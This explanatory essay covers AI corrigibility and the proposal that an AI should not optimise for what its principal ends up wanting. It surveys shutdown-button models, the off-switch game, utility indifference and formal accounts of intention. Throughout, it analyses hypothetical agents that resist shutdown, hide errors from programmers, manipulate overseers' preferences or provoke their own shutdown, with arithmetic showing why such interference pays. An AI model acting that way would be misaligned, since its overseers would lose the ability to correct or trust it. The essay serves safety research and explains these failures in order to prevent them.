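# Corrigibility by designing an AI not to optimise for what the human ends up wanting

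## Why an AI that accepts correction might try to change what people want

In AI safety, a corrigible AI is one that accepts correction, modification or shutdown and does not try to prevent them, including by trying to influence the people who decide. Developers are unlikely to get a powerful system's goals exactly right at the first attempt, so they will want to fix them later. A system that resists the fix is more dangerous the more capable it is. An AI's principal is the person or group whose instructions and corrections it should accept.

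A principal can correct an AI only while they want to. An AI that changes what its principal wants can therefore escape correction without disobeying any orders. One proposed remedy is an AI that informs people but does not optimise for what they end up wanting. Byrnes (2026) examined this idea and several alternatives in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*.

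The usual definition of corrigibility comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible system at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they have broken. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself, and ensures that any system it builds is corrigible too. Nayebi (2026) still uses that paper's conditions. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, state the requirement more briefly, saying that the agent must follow a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". Hardly anyone objects to all influence, and this definition leaves open which influence is inappropriate.

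### Why a goal gives a reason to protect the goal

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions by how well they serve an objective, and a utility function expresses that objective as a number, where higher is better. Suppose a newspaper builds an agent to win as many new subscribers as possible, and the editors later decide they would rather look after their existing readers. If they rewrite the goal, fewer new subscribers will arrive. That is a loss by the agent's current goal, so the agent has a reason to prevent the rewrite. It doesn't need a survival instinct to have this reason, and almost any other goal would give it a similar one.

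Soares and colleagues make this argument for an arbitrary utility function U. In most cases, U scores higher if the agent keeps maximising it, so the agent has a reason to prevent changes to U. This holds even if the agent learns that its programmers made a mistake and meant to give it a different function, U\*, because switching to U\* scores poorly under U whatever the programmers intended. The discovery also gives the agent a reason to hide the mistake, since the programmers will leave it alone as long as they believe U and U\* are the same.

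The claim that almost every agent guards its goals has exceptions. Christiano (2017), in an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, points to agents that serve their overseer's short-term preferences. The overseer normally wants the machine to stop when someone presses the off button, so such an agent stops without needing a special mechanism. Christiano also expects the agent to predict fairly easily that the overseer would object to deception. But the agent's good behaviour now depends on what the overseer prefers, so it matters whether the agent could gain by changing those preferences.

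### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues reduce the problem to a single button that stops the agent. With a simple program, the programmers can easily write code that halts it when someone presses the button. This becomes difficult when the system is capable enough to weigh other options, because it could disable the shutdown code, physically block access to the button, or influence the programmers until they no longer want to press it. Byrnes also contrasts an AI that disables the button with one that uses its "silver tongue" to persuade the human not to press it, and observes that both conflict with what people ordinarily mean by corrigibility.

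A little arithmetic shows how both routes arise from one incentive. In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. Say that carrying on with its ordinary goal is worth v to the agent, and that shutting down after a press earns it a fixed reward c. Left alone, the programmers will refrain from pressing with probability q. The agent has some way of interfering that costs it x and raises that probability by d. Interfering pays whenever

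d × (v − x − c) > q × x.

Suppose an agent values carrying on at 100 and shutdown at 0, and the programmers are equally likely to press the shutdown button or not. If the agent leaves them alone, its expected value is 50. If it can raise its chance of survival to 90% by doing something that reduces the value of carrying on to 95, its expected value is 85.5, so it interferes. A bigger reward for shutdown does not straightforwardly help. If shutdown is worth 200, leaving the programmers alone yields 150, but making a press 90% likely, with the same reduction in the value of carrying on, yields 189.5. The agent therefore gains by provoking its own shutdown, if need be by doing something alarming. If shutdown is worth exactly 100, neither kind of interference benefits the agent, and a family of designs known as utility indifference tries to maintain that balance in general.

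The inequality doesn't depend on whether the agent cuts a wire or makes a persuasive speech. Both can produce the same change in probability, so the agent will use whichever is easier, even though they pose very different problems for the engineer who has to rule them out.

### Why persuasion is harder to forbid

An engineer can test whether a shutdown button stops the machine when someone presses it. If the AI persuades its principal not to want to press the button, the button will still pass that test and the principal will still be free to press it.

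Soares and colleagues think that penalising an agent for deception or manipulation would fail, because the penalty can only cover whatever definition of deception the programmers wrote down. An agent that still benefits when the programmers believe something false has a reason to search for unusual ways to cause that belief that fall outside the definition. They add that running such a search is already a mistake, even if everyone expects it to find nothing. It would be better to design the agent so that it never has an incentive to deceive.

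More fundamentally, a person's wants have no correct state to compare against, or none that is easy to find. Someone wondering whether to move abroad for a job does not already have an answer. What they end up wanting depends on what they learn, and probably on who tells them and in what order. An instruction to "do what the human wants" is therefore incomplete, because it could refer to what they want now, what they will want next year, or what they would want after thinking for much longer, and these can conflict.

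Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. It is not obvious which request the assistant should obey. Suppose its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than nagging her about vegetables. The assistant would then soothe her, and she would eat badly and be sincerely content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

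Asking Alice cannot settle the question, because her answer depends on whether she is asked before or after her wants change. Byrnes makes the same point about brainwashing. The victim will by definition be glad of it afterwards, so any attempt to influence someone ought to be judged by the views they held beforehand. This rule helps with brainwashing but is less helpful when Alice changed her mind because she had learnt something.

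### Counsel and manipulation

Counsel is an acceptable way of changing what someone believes or wants, and manipulation is an unacceptable way. Some cases are clear. A doctor reports that a scan has found a tumour, and a patient who wanted a holiday now wants an operation. A salesman claims that an offer ends tonight when it will run all month, and a customer who wanted to think it over now wants the car. Two friends want to stop you lending money to a third. One tells you that he never repaid his last two loans, and the other sulks until you give in. In each case somebody wants something new because another person set out to influence them, so the presence of influence does not distinguish counsel from manipulation.

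True statements can also be used to manipulate people. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate, though these are the same fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) discusses a common defence of such framing, which is that the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other and so does no wrong by choosing the more persuasive way. It replies that having to choose does not by itself justify that choice, just as a passenger on a packed train, who is bound to bump into people, is not entitled to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors.

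Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Some say it bypasses a person's reason, usually by staying hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Others treat it as trickery, which fits Iago but not the nagging teenager. A third group treats it as pressure short of coercion, such as a doctor making it plain that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, but this leaves out lies told without any pressure. Manipulation could be defined as either trickery or pressure, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that leaves unexplained what makes them forms of the same thing. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary. Byrnes suspects that the distinction is partly a matter of approval, since people tend to call an interaction "counsel" when it seems good to them and "manipulation" when it seems bad.

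The clear cases are still clear, and in ordinary life a rough sense of the difference is usually enough. But it is a poor specification for an optimiser, because the search that Soares and colleagues describe, if it is running, will find cases that whoever wrote the definition did not think of. A ban on all influence would rule out too much. One thing Christiano wants from a corrigible AI is help to "make better decisions and clarify my preferences", which an AI that never changed anybody's mind could not give.

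### Plans and goals

Distinguishing terminal preferences from instrumental ones makes the problem smaller. A terminal preference is for something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental preference is for something they want only as a means. Max Harms, a researcher who works on corrigibility, gave an example from his own drive home from work in a discussion under Byrnes's post. He had planned to go through a small town, but found that an accident had closed the road and took a detour through the country. Once he learned of the closure, he no longer had his instrumental preference for reaching the town, but he still wanted to get home, which counts as a terminal preference in this example.

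Much advice, like news of the closed road, changes a person's plan without changing what they want. The patient with the tumour wanted to stay alive all along, and the diagnosis changed the plan. Harms would happily let an AI tell him that a shop is shut, but he would not want it to change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He also worries about an AI that warps his values with a series of facts, so he does not treat accuracy as a guarantee against this.

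How much this helps with shutdown is less clear. An AI can talk its principal out of pressing the button without changing any terminal preference. The newspaper's agent could convince the editors that switching it off this month would bankrupt them. They would want to know that if it were true, but the agent could also keep itself running by lying about it, and their deepest values would be unchanged. The distinction separates changes of plan from changes of goal, and a principal can lose control through either. Byrnes's complaint is more practical. He has no good idea how to instil something so abstract in the brain-like kind of AI he studies.

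### Uncertainty and the off-switch game

Perhaps an AI would leave people's wants alone if its only purpose were to serve those wants and it knew it was uncertain what they were. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known argument along these lines, using a small game between a human and a robot. The robot receives the same payoff as the human but is unsure what she values. It can act at once without consulting her, announce the action and wait so that she has the chance to switch it off, or switch itself off for a payoff of zero.

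Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth minus 10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot waits and she is rational, she will allow the action if it is good for her and press the switch if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 6. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot grows more certain, and it can disappear if the human chooses badly. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. They also note that the game has a single round and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information.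 A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

For preference change, the more important limit is that the action's value to the human is fixed before the game begins, and no move can change it. This would not hold if the robot could first talk to the human until she liked the action, whatever she thought of it before. If her opinion after the talk set the score, persuasion would guarantee 10, while waiting would be worth 6. The switch would still work, but she would not press it. The robot's uncertainty about what she wants would not protect her, because the robot could change what she wants instead of finding out. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper on the game, acknowledges this gap. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists among the open problems how to keep AI systems from having an incentive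 to change human preferences "in order to make them easier to satisfy". He believes that social media algorithms that maximise clicks already do something similar by making their users more predictable.

Soares and colleagues had raised a related doubt about relying on uncertainty the year before the game appeared. In their example, an agent must maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would have good reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it is unsure only about which drug to use.

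In a toy model by Carroll and colleagues, an AI can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Bob initially rates exposure at minus 100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at plus 100. If the AI is scored at each step by Bob's opinion at that step, its best policy over any run of three or more steps is to convert him and keep him converted. Bob would initially have forbidden every exposure, even for a future in which he had come to believe the theories, but once converted he would want the exposures to continue even if he later stopped believing.

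## What it means not to optimise for what someone ends up wanting

The AI in the model about Bob converts him because its score depends on what he comes to think. An obvious response is to remove that dependence. Byrnes describes an AI that gives people relevant information but has "no opinion either way about what we ultimately wind up wanting". The information may well change their minds, but the AI never picks it to steer them in a specific direction.

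Byrnes thinks this fits how people already think about manipulation. If someone lies to you about what a button does and you press it, most people will attribute the result to the liar's wishes rather than yours. If an AI has no wishes about what you want, your choices can't result from its wishes in that way. He still rejects the idea, because he doubts that an AI can explain anything difficult without caring what its listener concludes.

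"Not optimising" is vague. It could describe an assistant that never changes anyone's mind, or one that often changes people's minds but pays no attention to doing so.

### An invented holiday

Suppose a client asks an AI travel assistant to arrange a holiday. She wants to go walking, and the best walking holiday available is worth 6 to her. A cruise is worth 2. If the assistant sends her plain facts about both, she still wants to walk. If it sends a glowing pitch for the cruise, there is a probability of 0.9 that she comes to want the cruise, which is then worth 10 to her. Otherwise she goes walking as planned.

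Suppose the assistant's score is her satisfaction with the holiday she ends up taking. Plain facts earn it 6. The pitch earns it

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6,

so it pitches. It needn't lie to do this, and she will probably come home delighted. But she asked for help with one thing and the assistant got her to want another, because the other was easier to satisfy.

The same sum covers the shutdown button, if the walking holiday stands for switching the assistant off and the cruise for leaving it running.

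### Would the AI bring the person back?

Byrnes suggests asking whether the AI optimises for what the human ends up wanting, using the broad definition of optimisation from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020). In this definition, an optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a much smaller set of targets, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

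One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, measures how far the square of the guess is from 2, and adjusts the guess to shrink the error. If you interrupt the program and change its current guess from 1.3 to 1.8, it still eventually prints the same answer. A team of builders behaves similarly. If you take down one of their walls at night, they put it back up in the morning. A satellite doesn't behave this way, because it stays in its new orbit if you nudge it. A bottle cap doesn't either, because it keeps water in the bottle but does nothing about a drop that is already outside.

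We can apply this to a person by changing what they want and checking whether the AI changes its behaviour to bring their wants back. Suppose the client's sister phones and talks her into the cruise. An assistant that isn't optimising for which holiday she wants would start answering her questions about cabins, while one optimising for her to want the walking holiday would start sending her photographs of mountains.

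A single phone call won't settle it. If the sister said, wrongly, that all the mountain huts had closed, any decent assistant would correct her, and the client would go back to wanting to walk just as if the assistant had been aiming for that. So the disturbances have to vary. Suppose the client wrongly believes that the cruise line has gone bankrupt. An assistant with no stake corrects this as well, while one that wants her to walk keeps quiet. Or suppose she has a good reason to prefer the cruise, such as a bad knee. The assistant with no stake accepts it, and the other one looks for a way round it. A stake shows up when the corrections all push in the same direction. (Correcting errors does give the assistant a stake in what she believes about huts and shipping companies. Byrnes thinks beliefs and desires are too entangled for this to be harmless.)

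Flint's definition applies to whole systems, which makes it hard to tell what the assistant contributes. The client may love hills so much that she drifts back to them without any help. Client and assistant together would then return to the same target after every disturbance, although the assistant did nothing. Flint warns that there is often no answer to which part of a system does the optimising. Someone who works to make money would have to stop if their liver failed, but it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is optimising for money, or whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Some systems are easier to divide than others. You can separate a robot from the vase it moves around, but no single part of a tree makes it grow to full height.

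An AI and the person it talks to can probably be separated fairly well, at least in a short conversation. One way to check where a client's wish comes from is to replace the assistant with a recording that sends the same messages whatever she does. If she still comes back to wanting the hills, that tendency is her own. Flint's concept of retargetability suggests another check. A tiny change to the memory of a robot that carries a vase to one place will make it carry the vase to another. An engineer could likewise change the entry that makes cruises score highest for the assistant, and see whether clients begin to want something else. If what they want changes to match the new entry, the assistant is optimising for what they want.

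The drift test misses at least one kind of case. An assistant might predict the client's reactions perfectly, write her one leaflet, and never contact her again. If her sister changes the client's mind the next day, nothing changes it back. Once the leaflet is sent, the assistant is no more an optimiser than the satellite is, yet it chose every word for its effect on her. To catch this case, we have to ask how the assistant chose the words rather than what happens afterwards.

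### Causing, foreseeing, aiming and preventing

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken its action had the action made no difference to that outcome. The definition assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so one can apply it to a machine without settling whether the machine has a mind.

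The formal version works with variables that describe the world, such as whether a patient survives. Suppose the agent does a, and compare this with a set R of other things it could have done. It intends to affect some variables O if there is a set O′, containing O, such that

E[u(a)] ≤ the largest value of E[u(a′ with O′ set as a would have set it)], for a′ in R,

where E[u] is expected utility, and if no smaller set than O′ would do. In other words, if you gave the agent the results it was after for free, it would have no further reason to do a.

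In the holiday example, a is the pitch, the alternative is plain facts, and the variable is the client's final preference. The pitch is worth 9.6. Suppose the assistant sent only the facts, but her preference still turned out exactly as if she had read the pitch. The facts would then also be worth 9.6, so the pitch would have no advantage. The assistant therefore intended to affect her preference. A further definition identifies the intended result as the one with the highest expected utility among those the assistant thought possible, which here is the cruise.

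With this account we can separate four things that an assistant might do about the client's preference.

An assistant can cause a change in what someone wants even if something else would have caused the same change. Suppose a woman asks for every trip available in May, the assistant sends the complete list, and she comes to want a cruise on it. The list caused her to want the cruise, even if her sister was about to mention it. In the same way, Suzy's rock causes a bottle to break even if Billy was waiting to throw his. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a definition of causation built to handle such cases.

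The assistant has dealt with many similar clients and expects that seven in ten will want a cruise if they see one listed. It sends the client the full list anyway, because she asked for it. It would have sent the same list even if her preference were already fixed and the list could not change it. So although the assistant foresaw that the list might affect her preference, it did not intend that effect.

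If an assistant lists a cruise first, with a sunset photograph, to make a client want it, the assistant is trying to change what she wants. This is true even if the pitch fails and she goes walking instead, as one client in ten does.

Suppose a user wants to walk, and the assistant leaves a cruise off its list because she would want the cruise if she saw it. The formal definition also counts this as an intention to affect her preference, since the assistant is aiming to prevent a change in it. If she were certain to go on wanting to walk, the assistant would have no reason to leave the cruise out.

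The proposal allows an AI to cause and foresee changes in what people want, but not to aim at causing or preventing them. An AI that guards people's preferences against change still has a stake in those preferences, though it may seem more respectful than one that sells them cruises. It would start sending the mountain photographs as soon as the sister rang, to keep the preference from changing. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, likewise distinguish an agent that doesn't intend to affect something from one that tries not to influence it and from one that tries to keep it constant.

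Foreseen changes are more contentious. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that whoever pulls the lever doesn't intend the one death, since they would have pulled it even if that person were going to survive. But they are fully to blame for the death under the paper's separate measure of blameworthiness, which in this case is how much pulling the lever raised the probability of that death. An assistant that knowingly turns seven clients in ten into cruise-goers would likewise not intend to do so, but would bear a good deal of responsibility for it. The proposal doesn't address such side effects.

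### Cases that strain the distinction

Some AI systems can gain from influencing people's preferences without favouring any particular preference. A system that recommends videos, for example, might gain from having predictable viewers. It would gain equally from someone becoming a football fan or an opera fan, so in the ordinary sense it isn't optimising for what they end up wanting, but it would still work to narrow the tastes of anyone who liked a bit of everything. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish intending to affect a variable from intending a particular value of it. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation goes wrong. The video system intends to affect its viewers' preferences, so the proposal can exclude it only by excluding this broader kind of intention.

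An aim can be hard to identify when someone has two motives for the same act. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he gains 50 units of utility from each death. He would have planted the bomb even if it could not affect Rufus, because it would still kill Sibella, and vice versa. Considering each death separately therefore gives the absurd result that he intended neither. Louis loses his reason to plant the bomb only when both deaths are going to happen anyway, which is why the formal definition allows for larger sets of variables.

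An AI could easily be in Louis's position. Suppose the travel assistant loses 1 point for the effort of making the pitch, gains 2 for a longer conversation, and gains 3.6 for making the client want the cruise. If her preference were already settled, it would still make the pitch to prolong the conversation. An auditor who checked only that would wrongly conclude that the assistant was not trying to influence what she wants.

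A harder problem is that what someone intends can depend on which variables we use to model the situation. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops before reaching the five people only because it hits the man on the side track. If we use one variable for whether the trolley hits him and another for whether he dies, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him, because the collision is what stops the trolley. If we use a single variable for both, they intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way. They think a single variable is appropriate when the person can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

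Suppose the travel assistant is scored on bookings. Its pitch excites the client, which leads her to book a cruise and also gives her a lasting taste for cruises. If the model separates the excitement from the taste, the assistant intended the excitement and the taste was a by-product. If the model treats them as one thing, the assistant intended to change what she wants. The pitch is the same in both cases. An AI trying to avoid shutdown could similarly soothe its principal, and under a model that separates the principal's mood from their preferences, it did not intend to change those preferences. This suggests that engineers should define "what the person wants" broadly enough to include moods, trust and attention, although the broader the definition, the less the AI can do.

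The verdict also depends on which alternatives we compare. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her, because he would have had the money either way. Similarly, if the assistant's only alternatives are other cruise pitches that work equally well, then under the definition it doesn't intend to change the client's mind, so the alternatives have to include giving the client plain facts. Formal designs for such an AI face the same question when they need a baseline, a default action against which to measure the AI's influence.

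We don't usually say that someone "intends" an unlikely outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that we would say the buyer of a lottery ticket hopes to win, not that they intend to. This difference matters little for safety. If an AI sends a message to ten million people because the message has a one in a thousand chance of changing each person's mind, it can expect to change ten thousand minds.

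### Does corrigibility already exclude this?

This might not need a separate proposal, if an AI that optimises for what its principal wants is not corrigible to begin with. The question came up in April 2018 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about corrigibility took place. A user called zhukeepa had posted a story about an AI that is corrigible in roughly Christiano's sense and still leads people somewhere terrible. It ends wars, cures diseases and uploads people into a virtual world, with their approval at every step. They end up in permanent bliss, unwilling to think about anything else, including the animals still suffering on Earth. zhukeepa compared the AI to a messiah who listens to criticism, hides nothing and sincerely wants to help, and whose followers might drink cyanide if he thought it a good idea. zhukeepa doubted that "manipulation" was a natural category,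 because people often influence each other while honestly believing they are only helping, and thought that the AI could corrupt people's values and remain corrigible.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that behaviour an AI optimises to have some effect on the human is close to the central case that corrigibility is meant to rule out. In the commenter's view, this depends on the optimisation the AI applies, regardless of what the AI believes about its own motives.

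zhukeepa answered that an AI which seeks people's approval now still has to settle countless other things about them. If someone told you to keep an infant alive in the wilderness without optimising for any other effect on the infant, you wouldn't know how to proceed. The reply was that you would, since you could just choose whatever gives the infant the best chance of survival. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account the reply is right, as far as it goes. The infant will grow up shaped by what you did, and you will have caused and perhaps foreseen this without aiming at it.

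But another participant pointed out that choosing whatever best ensures survival could easily involve manipulation. An AI asked to help someone survive might convert them to a religion because a church would give them a support group. This participant preferred to call that a failure of corrigibility, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition supports the choice. The AI would have no reason to preach if the user were going to join the church anyway, so it aimed at the conversion as a means. One commenter was less sure about the religion example. They had no doubt that it would be a failure of corrigibility if an AI asked to keep someone safe controlled that person's mind so that they wanted to spread the AI, but they wondered whether the general idea was ill-defined.

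By the end, zhukeepa had withdrawn a claim that the AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men, but still expected it to push them in some undesirable direction. The remaining disagreement was about whether people reflect well, which no definition of corrigibility can settle. If they do, zhukeepa thought, an AI that seeks only their present approval leaves few important issues unresolved.

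In a comment posted the same month under Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano agreed that nobody had pinned down a useful notion of corrigibility or found a training method that he believed would ensure it. So even if the commenter who objected to zhukeepa's story is right about what corrigibility is meant to exclude, engineers would still have to work out how to exclude it.

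### The argument for the proposal

Byrnes presents the idea in a paragraph and doesn't set out a full argument for it. It can be reconstructed with three premises:

1. Influence on preferences is dangerous in a capable AI when the AI selects it for its effect on them.
2. An AI with no stake in final preferences does not select for that effect.
3. Influence that nobody selected for this effect is no worse than the influence of books, events and other people.

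If all three premises hold, an AI that does not optimise for what people end up wanting makes them no more likely to lose control of their own wishes than they are in ordinary life. Without premise 3, the other two imply only that the AI avoids one kind of danger, and there could be others.

**Premise 1** is about what a search can find. Suppose one message in a thousand would make the client want the cruise. An assistant that picks messages for unrelated reasons will hit on it about once in a thousand attempts, while one that is looking for it and can predict her reactions will find it every time. The better the AI is at predicting, the larger this gap becomes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare this kind of vulnerability to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if you fumble with it at random or use it as a mallet. They also borrow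 a distinction from computer security between accidental and deliberate actions. If a program makes you type "delete" and the name of your project before it erases anything, you are unlikely to erase the project by accident, but someone who means to erase it still can.

The premise may be too broad. A doctor who tries several ways of describing lung disease until a patient wants to quit smoking is choosing descriptions for their effect on the patient's preferences, and most people would be glad of it. One could reply that a doctor, unlike a highly capable AI, is a weak optimiser whom the patient can ignore. But then the danger depends on the optimisation's strength and aim as well as on whether it happens, and a complete ban would rule out some good advice along with the manipulation.

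Premise 2 is almost true by definition for an agent that only maximises its score. If two messages differ only in what they lead the client to want, and her wants don't affect the score, the messages score the same. But it is hard to ensure that her wants don't affect the score. The newspaper's agent had a reason to change the editors' opinions even though those opinions were not part of its score. Almost anything a principal might ask an AI to do depends at some point on what the principal wants, so leaving preferences out of the score isn't enough. This is why Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives, which count only the effects of an action that do not pass through the person's preferences.

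Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an AI might also systematically influence people's preferences without any incentive to do so, if those preferences are statistically related to what it is rewarded for. Suppose the travel assistant is rewarded for lively conversation, and the liveliest messages happen to be cruise pitches. It has no incentive to change what a client wants, and would send her the same messages even if nothing could change her mind, but many clients are still persuaded to take cruises.

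Training can also introduce this kind of optimisation. Suppose the developers try out many versions of the assistant and keep the one whose clients give the best ratings after their holidays. That version may simply have a habit of praising cruises. It never predicts what a client will want, and it would praise cruises even to someone who was certain to refuse. Examined by itself, it passes every test described so far, yet the developers' procedure selected it because it changes what people want. As with Flint's liver, the optimisation belongs to the whole system, here the loop of assistant, clients, ratings and developers, rather than to one component. Premise 2 therefore holds only if nothing in that loop, including the process that produced the AI, optimises for final preferences.

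Premise 3 relies on the fact that people already live among influences that nobody designed for them. A chance conversation or a novel someone happens to pick up can change what they want from life, and we don't usually think that their autonomy has suffered. Many of these influences also pull in different directions. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesise that a person's political beliefs may be fairly stable, meaning that influence not aimed at those beliefs is unlikely to do harm, because most people can think critically when they face many influences at once.

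The comparison with books and other people is less favourable than it looks. Ordinary life already includes a good deal of influence selected to change what people want, such as most advertisements and many books. People have had time to learn to discount it, but they may not do the same with an assistant they believe has no stake in what they choose. Scale also matters. The accidental preferences of a thousand travel agents will partly cancel out, but one assistant serving all their clients has a single set of quirks, which could move everyone the same way without anyone intending it.

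There is also no good way to check in advance that people's preferences are stable. One can show that they are unstable by finding some ordinary behaviour that harms them without being aimed at them, but Farquhar and colleagues describe proving that they are stable as an open challenge.

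## Removing the AI's reason to influence preferences

Like the newspaper's agent, an AI can gain from changing what people want even if its score isn't defined in terms of their preferences. To build an AI with no stake in people's final preferences, engineers have to find and remove these gains. Utility indifference does this by compensating the AI so that it expects the same score whatever the person comes to want. Path-specific objectives instead calculate the score as if the AI's actions had not affected the person's preferences.

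*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that a good goal alone would protect people from being killed but not from being manipulated. An AI that is certain its goal is to maximise total human welfare would not kill everyone, because that would defeat the goal. But only a few people can override the AI. If it manipulated ten overseers into never using their veto, the harm to them would be a tiny part of a total that covers eight billion people. The argument assumes that the AI adds up welfare person by person, that the harm stays with the overseers, and that the AI sees no value in being corrected. An AI that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a reason not to manipulate them.

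### Compensating the AI

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. Its makers surround it with explosives, and someone sits with a finger on the detonator. If the AI decides to turn on them, it will first have to deal with the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail. Its makers could then still blow it up.

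They could try to set the value of destruction equal to the value of a successful betrayal. But they would have to know what betrayal is worth to the AI, and if they knew that, they could simply set it to zero. Armstrong's method doesn't require this knowledge. Let X be an event with two possible results, 0 and 1, where 1 sets off the explosives, and let u be the AI's original utility function. For any history leading up to X, let U₀ be the average utility the AI expects if the result is 0, and U₁ the average if it is 1. The new utility function v is

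v = u, if X = 0

v = u − U₁ + U₀, if X = 1.

After a result of 1, the AI expects U₁ − U₁ + U₀, which is U₀. It expects the same after a result of 0, so it doesn't care which result is more likely. The correction is the same for every outcome that could follow a result of 1, so the AI still ranks those outcomes as it did before.

In the holiday example, X is 1 if the client comes to want the cruise. The cruise is then worth 10 to her and the walking holiday would have been worth 6, so the correction is minus 4. The pitch now earns the assistant

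0.9 × (10 − 4) + 0.1 × 6 = 6,

the same as plain facts. And if the client comes to want a cruise for her own reasons, the assistant will still look for a good one, because it loses the same 4 points on every cruise.

Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement for X to something like a coin toss, partly because an AI cannot predict the result. If the AI became certain that the result would be 1, U₀ would be an average over worlds it considered impossible, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. He also warns that an AI that rewrites its own code might remove the correction or find ways around it.

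A person's change of mind is very unlike a quantum measurement, since the assistant can both predict it and cause it. Soares and colleagues adapt the method to such cases with a correction that depends on what the agent does. In their model of the shutdown button, let a be the agent's action before the programmers decide whether to press, N the programmers' utility function for normal operation, and S one that rewards shutting down. The agent maximises

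U = N, if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(a), if someone presses it,

where f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a].

Each E is an average over what might happen after action a, given that someone did or did not press the button. The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if left running, so it has nothing to gain by preventing a press. The second term subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it has nothing to gain by provoking one. The correction has to keep adjusting, because an agent that starts out indifferent to a press will not stay indifferent if it wins the lottery and continuing to run becomes worth more. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent will shut down properly after a press, and that it will not give up any utility, however little, to make a press more or less likely.

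### Where compensation fails

The same proof implies that, until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly as if nobody ever will. It therefore has no reason to prepare for a press. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button. If leaving out this feature gains 0.01 points on the normal task and makes a shutdown 1,000 points worse, the agent will leave it out, because the correction adds the 1,000 points back.

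In a stranger failure, the agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. But it could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average score without a press is 10. Compensation raises the score after a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", the philosopher David Lewis's phrase for acting to get good news rather than good results. Conversely, if the agent knows its programmers tend to shut it down after what it considers very good news, it has a reason to change the programmers so that they stop doing this.

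Suppose the walking holiday is worth 10 to the client in sunshine and 2 in rain, with even odds, which still averages 6. The assistant could schedule a cruise pitch that always works, to be sent only if the forecast turns bad. The client would then still want to walk only in the cases where it was going to be sunny. Walking is worth 10 on average in those cases, so the correction would make the cruise cases worth 10 to the assistant too. The assistant would therefore have a reason to change her mind whenever rain was coming, even though the design was meant to remove any such reason.

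The problem arises from averaging over the cases in which nobody happens to press the button, because the agent can influence which cases those are. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this. Carey and Everitt describe one such design, causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016. It scores a plan in two imagined cases and adds the results. In one case, something outside the agent's control sets the instruction to "carry on", and in the other it sets the instruction to "shut down". The arm no longer helps, because holding the button unpressed doesn't make heads any more likely. The machinery code now matters, because it affects the imagined shutdown.

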